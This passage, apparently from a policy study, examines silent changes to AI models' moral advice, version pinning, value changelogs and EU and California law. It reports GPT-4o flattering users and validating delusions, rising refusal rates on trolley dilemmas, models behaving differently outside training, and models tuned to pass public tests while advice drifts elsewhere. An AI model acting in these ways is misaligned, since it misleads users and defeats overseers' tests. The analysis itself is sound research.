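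An alias and a snapshot can lead to the same system for months. When Ristea and Mavroudis sent requests under both names in spring 2026, 121 of the 129 configuration codes they recorded for the snapshot also appeared under the alias. Pinning makes a difference when the developer points the alias at a different snapshot. Someone who used only the alias may then be unable to find out which snapshot she had been using. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, used undated aliases and concedes that the snapshots that answered can't be recovered, which leaves only the collection dates and saved replies as evidence of what it tested.

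Developers eventually retire their snapshots. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI and Google publish lists of shutdown dates with suggested replacements. Pinning therefore only postpones change. A company that pinned an Opus model in February 2026 and kept it for a year would skip at least four releases and then have to take all their changes at once.

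In a chat application, the developer usually chooses the version and can remove a model while leaving it available to programmers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but Himmelreich was still sending requests to the August 2024 snapshot in March. Ristea and Mavroudis tested three GPT-4o snapshots until 10 May.

A former ChatGPT user with some technical skill could have paid for the same access, but she might not have got the same advice. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half in ChatGPT and half through the developer interface. Another model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific ideas. GPT-4o referred this user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the interface. Harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, was nearly twice as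 intense through the interface. The researchers assume that the underlying model was the same in both places. If so, the difference came from what ChatGPT adds to the model, such as the system prompt, which a pinned snapshot doesn't include.

### Nine days with one snapshot

Himmelreich's trolley study tested version pinning by accident. He asked the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o the original question, whether to pull the lever, on 5 March 2026 and again on 14 March. The replies came back with the same version name on both dates. Pfeffer and colleagues had earlier asked the same snapshot the same question.

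| Date | Replies | Yes (%) | Outright refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues, second half of 2024 | 1,000 | 41.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 March 2026 | 1,000 | 30.3 | 13.7 |
| 14 March 2026 | 100 | 14 | 21 |

The drop in March is unlikely to be due to chance. If the underlying rate were still 30.3 percent and the replies were independent, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 100 would contain 14 or fewer yes answers. Himmelreich thinks OpenAI may have changed its safety filters, but he can't rule out other changes to the serving system. The rise in refusals fits his suggestion, but refusals rose by only about 7 points while yes answers fell by 16. A new filter could explain the whole drop only if it also made the model more likely to hedge or answer no.

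It may also be that nothing changed between the two dates. OpenAI may run many configurations of a snapshot at once, and the 100 requests on 14 March may have reached only a few of them. The replies would then not be independent, and two batches sent on the same afternoon could differ as much as the two sent nine days apart.

It is also unclear whether the snapshot's verdict changed. Of the replies that gave a clear yes or no, 57 percent were yes in Pfeffer and colleagues' data and 45 percent on 14 March. The second figure rests on only 31 replies, so the difference could easily be chance. The share of replies that gave such an answer clearly fell, from 72 percent in 2024 to 31 percent on 14 March.

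### What a system fingerprint would have shown

OpenAI calls the configuration codes in its replies system fingerprints. Himmelreich didn't record them, and he now recommends that researchers do so.

Comparing the codes from the two dates would probably have told him little, because the codes vary so much that new ones on 14 March would have been no surprise. On 11 March, three days before his second session, Ristea and Mavroudis began their survey, which included the same snapshot. Over two months they sent the snapshot 11,600 requests from one account, with the prompt and settings held constant, and received 129 different codes. The most common one appeared in only 10.2 percent of the replies.

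Grouping the replies by code would have been more useful. If the yes rate for each code had been the same on both dates but the mix of codes had changed, the configurations would explain the drop. If the yes rate had fallen among replies with the same code, the cause would be something the code doesn't track. Either way, Himmelreich would not have learned whether a filter, the hardware or the software was responsible, because OpenAI has never published exactly what the code covers. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer developer interface doesn't return it.

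### Seven weeks with one Claude model

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found a change in Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose undated name refers to a fixed snapshot. His main study put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in many equivalent forms, to separate each model's judgment of a dilemma from the effects of the question's form, such as a tendency to favour the option listed first or last.

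Huang compared 768 matched trials of Sonnet 4.6 from June and August 2026. With extended reasoning switched off, the effect of option order fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091. The bias from asking whether the model opposes an act, instead of whether it approves, stayed at 0.273. The model also began refusing to answer two veterinary dilemmas. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the share of trials in which the model reasoned at all fell from 59 percent in June to zero in August.

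Huang couldn't identify the cause and found no notice of a change. He argues that the loss of reasoning goes well beyond the minor differences Anthropic warns of. There are two reasons for caution. The estimate of the order effect comes from only 11 groups of questions, although two larger comparisons found similar drops. Huang also collected the data through a program that adds its own text to every request. That text stayed the same except for stamps giving the date and the program's version, which the model could read. A date stamp seems unlikely to halve one bias and leave the other untouched.

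Reducing an order effect is good in itself, since the order of two options is no reason to prefer one of them. But the reduction can change the advice. If the daughter had listed keeping the promise last in June and her brother had used the same words in August, they might have received different answers because the bias had shrunk by then.

Huang also found that models often give consistent answers under an unchanged name. He sent thousands of prompts to three other models, then sent the same prompts again days or weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 percent of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5 percent of the time after four. GPT-5.6 Luna matched its earlier answers only 85.6 percent of the time, but its average position on the dilemmas hardly moved, so most of the differences were probably random.

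### Names that promise less

Kirgis and colleagues found a larger change under a name that OpenAI never promised to keep stable. They accessed GPT-5 through "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI provides so that developers can test the model that ChatGPT uses. Between mid-August and early October 2025, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed completely. The obvious explanation is an update, since OpenAI can point the name at a new version, as Kaplan notes. But differences between test runs may have contributed, because the August conversations came from an earlier run of SpiralBench, the public test that Kirgis and colleagues adapted.

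Users of a chat application have even less information for telling whether a model has changed. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers questioned Claude models in the chat interface every day for about a month, and also asked the models when their training data ended. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered the end of August. On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer, and its average rating of hypothetical reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67. Its scores for actual presidential actions hardly changed.

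Models are often wrong about their own training, so the reported date is weak evidence by itself. But the date, the writing and the scores all changed together, so the researchers infer that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration. The six days fell within a single week, so something else temporary could have affected the scores, but it would also have to explain the new date. A user could have noticed the switch only by asking the model about itself, and few people seeking advice about a parent would think to do that.

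A routine check can miss such changes, so anyone who wants to know whether an adviser has changed on contested questions has to test it on those questions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how four models rated a pseudo-scientific claim before and after what it describes as a silent update to xAI's Grok in November 2025. It also included two control statements about evolution, one true and one false. All four models rated both correctly in every round, so the controls alone would not have revealed an update.

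The evidence is stronger for changed behaviour than for reversed moral verdicts. None of these studies shows a model switching from "keep the promise" to "break it" on the same dilemma while its name stayed the same. But they do show that users can't rule out such a switch just because the name hasn't changed.

### How GPT-4o changed and then disappeared

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, is a good argument for keeping old versions, at least inside the company. OpenAI reported that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI could withdraw it within days only because it still had the previous version.

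Programmers who had pinned an older snapshot didn't receive the update. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o under its general name a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built working habits around the old model, and others missed its warmth or described the change as losing a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, since Altman had reported 800 million weekly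 users the previous October.

The protests show that some users care a great deal about which version they talk to. They are weaker evidence that people want moral advice to stay the same across versions, since most of the complaints were about tone, companionship and creative work. A user may also have missed GPT-4o because it agreed with her more often.

### Arguments for keeping an old version

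Pinning partly answers the argument from silent change, because users can keep the version they have evidence about. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee spends three months comparing a model's advice with its own conclusions on 200 past cases. If the developer then replaces the model, most of that work loses its value. If the committee can pin the version it tested, the evidence still applies, apart from changes in the serving system. The committee could check for such changes by repeating perhaps 20 of the cases every month. Huang recommends a similar check to researchers who combine data from different dates.

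Pinning also helps an organisation treat people alike. A charity that advises families about dementia care could give the same answer in July as in March. But this works only while everyone uses the same version. If users each pick their own version, two families with the same problem can receive opposite advice on the same day, whereas an ordinary update at least changes the advice for everyone.

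A third benefit is that other people can check the advice later. If the siblings argued over the two answers, someone could ask the March version the same question many times and see whether its original answer was typical. Researchers also depend on being able to retest old versions, as Himmelreich found when he couldn't retest o1-mini.

### Arguments against

A pinned model keeps its mistakes. The doctor who used to lie to dying patients stopped after talking to their families. If a later version of an assistant had learned from similar accounts, a hospital that had pinned the earlier version would still be using one that advised doctors to lie. The hospital could defend its decision by pointing to its tests, but those tests might contain the same error.

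Some faults in a model need fixing more urgently than a debatable moral verdict. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues held in ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. A person who is losing touch with reality might prefer the older model because it encourages her. GPT-5 still flattered users and seldom contradicted them, so it should be improved, but its faults don't justify continuing to offer a worse model.

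The third problem is that users could choose whichever version agrees with them. Suppose the brother wants to hear that his sister must keep her promise, and that five versions are available, each with a 30 percent chance of saying so. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would agree with him is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Versions from one developer tend to give similar answers, so the real figure would be lower. He can also already try assistants from different companies. Still, access to old versions would make it easier for him to find a favourable verdict and present it to his sister as the advice of a respected assistant.

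These objections count more against pinning by private users than by organisations. The hospital committee chooses a version before it knows which cases will come up, tests it and has to answer for the results, whereas the brother would be choosing after seeing the verdicts. A reasonable policy would therefore let organisations pin a version for as long as they keep testing it, and give individuals a more limited option.

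### A fixed overlap or an archive for auditors

One limited option is an overlap period. For, say, three months after each release, the chat application would offer both the new version and the one it replaced, clearly labeled. In July the brother could then have asked both, and he would have known from opposite answers that the question was contested. People who relied on the old version could compare the two on their usual questions before the old one was withdrawn. The developer would need an exception for dangerous faults, since keeping the flattering version of GPT-4o available for three months would have been a mistake.

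During an overlap, users can still pick the more agreeable answer, although the temptation is smaller with two versions than with ten. The developer also has to pay to run both. With new releases every six to ten weeks, as with Claude Opus in 2026, a three-month overlap would often mean running three versions at once. A six-week overlap might give most users enough time to compare, but it wouldn't have helped the daughter, who had asked in March about a version that the developer replaced by July.

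The other option is to withdraw old versions from the public but keep them for auditors, such as independent researchers or a regulator. Users then can't pick whichever version gives the verdict they want, and they are protected from the old versions' faults, but auditors can still investigate complaints. The lack of such an archive has already caused trouble. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could produce sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States intervened. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

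Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes later study possible but doesn't give outsiders access. The weights also don't include the system prompt, the filters or the sampling settings, which seem the most likely causes of the changes that Himmelreich and Huang found. A useful archive would have to store these as well, with the dates each was in use.

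Auditors also need to know that the archived system is the one the public used. Ristea and Mavroudis describe two ways to check. In the first, the developer runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer with a record of the exact configuration, so any change produces a different record. This gives strong evidence, but the developer has to cooperate and do considerable engineering work. In the second, outsiders regularly send the public model a set of test questions and store the pattern of its replies for later comparison. This needs no permission, but the result is only a probability. The method must also tolerate the constant small variations in how a developer serves a model, and a developer that recognised the test questions could tune a new version to give the old replies.

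The two options help different people, so a developer could offer both. An overlap helps users who still have a decision to make. An archive would have helped the siblings only if they had asked for an investigation. An auditor could then have put their question to the March and July systems a hundred times each, with identical wording and the original system prompts. If the March system had answered "keep the promise" 45 times, the daughter would have learned that it had only about an even chance of giving her the firm advice she received in the spring.

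## Changelogs for value changes

Keeping an old version available helps only people who know that a newer one gives different advice. They could learn this from a value changelog, a published record of how and why a model's moral verdicts or guiding principles have changed. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer and colleagues similarly call for continuous monitoring and public reporting of how models reason about moral questions. Developers already publish a good deal about how they want their models to behave, but much less about how the models' verdicts have changed.

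### What developers publish now

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first Model Spec and promised to report on changes to it over the next year. Since February 2025, the company has kept the text on GitHub, where anyone can compare two versions line by line. That month, it also said it would no longer write a blog post about every update.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and a fifth followed on 29 October 2026. Much of the new material concerned teenagers and models that act on a user's behalf. The October 2025 revision came closer to moral advice, adding a section that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. The section's examples include relationship advice. In that edition, OpenAI (2025) promises to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the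 reasons for them, and to disclose more when it significantly adapts that behaviour by other means, such as system messages.

The release notes also describe updates to the models themselves. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Instant now gave clearer and more relevant answers to people seeking advice, and put the most important information first. The entry doesn't mention whether any of the advice changed. OpenAI's separate *Changelog* for programmers covers matters such as new models and access tiers.

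Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is its constitution for Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026. The new text explains at length the character and values Anthropic hopes Claude will have, and Anthropic expects to revise it in important ways. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. The emphasis on virtue makes Claude's verdicts harder to predict from the text, because Claude has to weigh considerations that the text leaves open. Anthropic also publishes dated system prompts for the Claude apps. Readers can find new instructions by comparing two prompts, but they usually have to guess the reasons for them.

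Both companies release system cards, which report on tests of a new model. The behaviour sections mostly give average scores for traits such as flattery and deception. Cacioli's comparisons showed that an average can stay steady even when many results on individual questions change.

### A revision that bears on moral advice

The October 2026 revision reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The important passage for someone who asks what she ought to do is about models that privately decide what a person "really" wants. OpenAI writes, as quoted by thezvi, that such a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should consider how the user might respond to facts she lacks or to a chance to think more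 carefully. It can raise these points with her, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

This resembles the ideal adviser theories, except that OpenAI leaves the decision to the actual person. In the care-home case, GPT might ask the daughter how she would feel about either choice in a year. It is less clear whether GPT would also tell her that the promise is binding. The passage is about what users want, not what is right, so a model could follow it and still give a firm moral verdict.

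OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision by saying that as models become smarter and take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't address. That is a good reason not to rely on literal instructions alone, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose this particular balance between respecting a user's choice and challenging it.

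Other parts of the revision could also affect moral advice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. If those norms changed, the model's advice could change too, even if the text stayed the same. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes new guidance on using what someone has said before. In its example, GPT helps a person compare job offers using priorities she mentioned earlier, provided it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. The siblings could therefore get different answers from the same version because they had different conversation histories.

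The revision also shows why it matters how a developer labels its changes. OpenAI described the removal of many passages as retiring detailed style guidance. Thezvi found that whole sections on loving humanity and being curious had gone, and objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The official changelog states that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which users can override. Readers have to compare the new text with the old to see that this used to be a root rule, which nobody could override, although the practical difference may be small.

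### Principles, training and verdicts

A changelog can record changes in the developer's written principles, its training methods, or the model's verdicts. The Model Spec's history covers only the principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec with a written constitution and argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This is true of the rules, but the model's verdicts can change without anyone announcing it.

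OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, since the company usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training may accidentally teach something that conflicts with the text. Training can't cover every situation that users bring. And a model may learn to give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. A new sentence about promises in the Spec might therefore change the model's verdicts at once, months later or never. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, after the October revision, OpenAI again acknowledged that its current models didn't fully reflect the text.

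Old verdicts can also survive a change of principle because developers often train new models partly on answers that older models wrote. Some of the older models' attitudes may pass to the new ones along with their skills.

The opposite mismatch occurred in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users even though the Model Spec already included an instruction not to. A changelog of principles would have shown no change that week.

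Even a model that tries to follow an unchanged text has to interpret it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the example of a line about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and concedes that a model could read it in many ways and rank the same answers differently as a result. Two versions could likewise read the passage on human agency differently and give the siblings opposite advice.

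Unintended changes are the hardest to record in a changelog, because a developer can't announce a change it doesn't know about. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spends reasoning in its faster settings, and by mistake also shortened it in the "Extended" setting, which it didn't restore until 4 February. The release notes describe the error but not its effect on the answers. In June 2025, OpenAI caught a problem with a new snapshot of its o4-mini model within a week and withdrew it, after automated monitoring detected more content flags (filter warnings about unsuitable material). Changed advice about keeping a promise would probably raise no such warnings if it still sounded sensible.

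The public tests that accompany the Model Spec don't fill this gap either. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a reply complies if its median grade is at least 6. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe attribute some of the general improvement to grading older models against newer rules.

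These figures measure compliance with the Spec, and two compliant replies can contradict each other. If the March and July answers were both honest, tactful and respectful of the user's right to choose, both could score 7, and the compliance rate would stay the same even though the advice had reversed.

### An entry for the care-home case

A value changelog would start from the verdicts and work back to the training and the principles. The table shows what the developer in the care-home case might have published in July. All the figures are invented.

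| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions compared | The March and July systems, each with its own system prompt and filters; no conversation history; reasoning on and off |
| Public test cases | 500 dilemmas about promises and family care, in six neutral wordings, with 20 answers to each wording |
| Flip rate against noise | The usual verdict changed in 45 cases (9 percent). Two runs of the March system differed in 10 cases (2 percent) |
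| Direction | 36 changes towards keeping the promise and 9 away from it. In the care-home case, "keep it" rose from 10 to 90 percent of answers |
| Intended or not | Not intended. The likely cause is new training examples about finishing agreed tasks. Retraining without them removed 30 of the 45 changes |
| Reason | In 12 cases, the new answer finds a safe way to keep the promise that the old one missed. No general reason found |
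| Known regressions | In 5 cases, the new verdict is clearly worse. In one, a man must lend his car as promised, although the borrower is drunk |
| Remaining disagreement | In 28 cases, including the care-home case, reviewers who didn't know which answer was newer remained divided |

The developer should also state who received the new version. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that OpenAI updated GPT-6 on 29 October 2026 to reduce flattery. The update applied to Free and Go users and to people who hadn't signed in. For Plus and Pro users, it affected only the model that ChatGPT can switch to after they reach their message limit. That evening, a sister on the Free plan and her brother on Plus could both have asked "GPT-6" about their father and reached versions that differed in how readily they agreed with the user.

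The entry separates the cause of the shift from the reasons for the new verdicts. Examples about finishing tasks may have produced the July answer, but they don't justify its view of what the daughter owes her father. Since reviewers found no good reason for that reversal, under the rule borrowed from precedent the developer should restore the old verdict or let the model present both sides, and the entry should record which option the developer chose.

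For intended changes, OpenAI usefully distinguishes clarifications from changes of principle. In the *Collective alignment* project, it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to prompts on sensitive subjects, then had a reasoning model rank the same replies by the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI asked whether the existing principles already supported what people wanted. If so, clearer wording was enough. Otherwise, adopting their preference would mean changing a principle. A changelog should label each revision as one kind or the other, because a clarification shouldn't alter verdicts that already followed the principle.

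The project's limits also affect what a developer should put in the "reason" field. Participants judged examples one at a time, without weighing conflicts between principles, and OpenAI didn't ask them to confirm its final proposals. If a developer changed its model's advice on promises after such a survey, it should enter any actual reason it found in the participants' written justifications, rather than "most people preferred it".

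With this entry, the brother would have known that the developer didn't regard the July verdict as a correction of the March one. The entry wouldn't have solved Hatherley's problem of update opacity, since the developer could describe a pattern across 500 cases and still not know why the model changed its answer in one of them.

### Whether such a record would work

Developers could train their models to repeat the old answers to the public cases. That would be harmless where nobody has a reason to change those answers, but the model's advice might still change on similar unpublished cases. An outside auditor could therefore keep a second set of cases secret, publish only the totals and replace some cases after each release. If 2 percent of the public verdicts changed and 9 percent of the secret ones did, the developer had probably trained the model to repeat its public answers. The public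 couldn't check whether the secret cases were fair until the auditor stopped using them and published them, so neither set is enough alone.

Few users would read the entries, just as few people read the Model Spec, but Infobae explained the Model Spec's October revision to Spanish speakers and thezvi examined the changes to the text. Hospital committees, researchers and journalists could use a value changelog in the same way. Someone asking about her father needs much less, perhaps a single line under the answer, such as "Our advice on promises to relatives changed in July. See both views." To avoid showing too many warnings, the developer could include the line only for kinds of questions on which verdicts had changed by much more than noise. But the experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that such a line might do little to change how much she trusts the answer.

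It is harder to prevent developers from inventing reasons afterwards. A company that finds an accidental shift may be tempted to describe it as a deliberate improvement, and its model could write the justification in seconds. This would be more difficult if the company filed a dated statement of intended changes with an auditor before training, because reviewers could compare the statement with the result. Reviewers would also need evidence for the claimed cause, such as the retraining in the hypothetical entry, and the developer should be able to write "no reason found" without penalty. These measures would not expose a company that planned to please its customers and filed a nobler reason in advance, but readers could still ask whether the stated reason supported the new verdicts.

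### What it costs to revise a specification

Publishing verdicts might also make bad ones harder to abandon. A developer might keep a verdict it no longer believed in if it expected the reaction Kreps and colleagues observed when leaders changed a moral position.

Revising a specification is already difficult. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. A substantial rewrite means seeking all that agreement again. The company may have built its training methods around the existing rules, and the people who wrote them may be proud of them. A new rule may also fail in ways nobody has seen, whereas the company knows from an enormous number of conversations where the existing rules fail.

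Customers also make a model's values harder to change. Firms build products expecting a model to refuse certain requests and accept others, and they may have to add filters or rewrite their software if its behaviour changes. Ordinary users get used to a model too, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. These pressures favour small edits, so a rule written for a limited assistant may still govern a far more capable one several years later.

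Public scrutiny can preserve good positions too. If people know that a company's model treats political parties impartially, the company can't easily make it favour one without a protest. So the aim should be to make only well-supported changes easier. A developer could draft alternative wording and test cases for contested rules before it needs them, and try the alternative with a small group. It could also mark some verdicts as provisional and set a date for reviewing them. OpenAI's stated aim is for the Spec to evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target".

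The first rule for a new situation deserves particular care because it tends to stay in place. Suppose an assistant gains a memory of earlier conversations, and the daughter asks about her promise again in July. The developer has to decide whether the assistant should mention that it gave her different advice in March. If it stays silent by default, people may come to expect an adviser that doesn't mention its past advice, and the developer will find it harder to introduce corrections later.

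### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on frontier models requires developers to tell users that a model's values or moral verdicts have changed.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, with exemptions for some open ones. Providers must keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how they trained and tested it, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. They only have to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 50 requires providers of systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but doesn't require them to say which version it is.

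A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, contains further commitments for developers of the most advanced models. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to report to the AI Office which principles a model should follow, how it should rank them and what its system prompt contains. The AI Office may thus receive much of what a changelog of principles would include, but none of this goes to the siblings.

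California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new or substantially modified model of this kind, they must publish details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore requires these larger developers to keep a changelog with reasons, but for how they manage dangers such as mass deaths, not for changes in a model's advice about a promise.

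EU consumer law comes closer to protecting the siblings. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 covers digital services that people pay for and many that they get in exchange for personal data. A company that supplies such a service over time may change it beyond what the contract requires only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason, and the company must inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for her, the company must tell her in advance, and she can usually end the contract. The directive doesn't mention values. A court might decide that a new answer about a promise is a change to the service, or that the company never undertook to keep its answers the same. Even if the company had a duty to inform her, a notice that it had updated its model might be enough, without any mention of promises.
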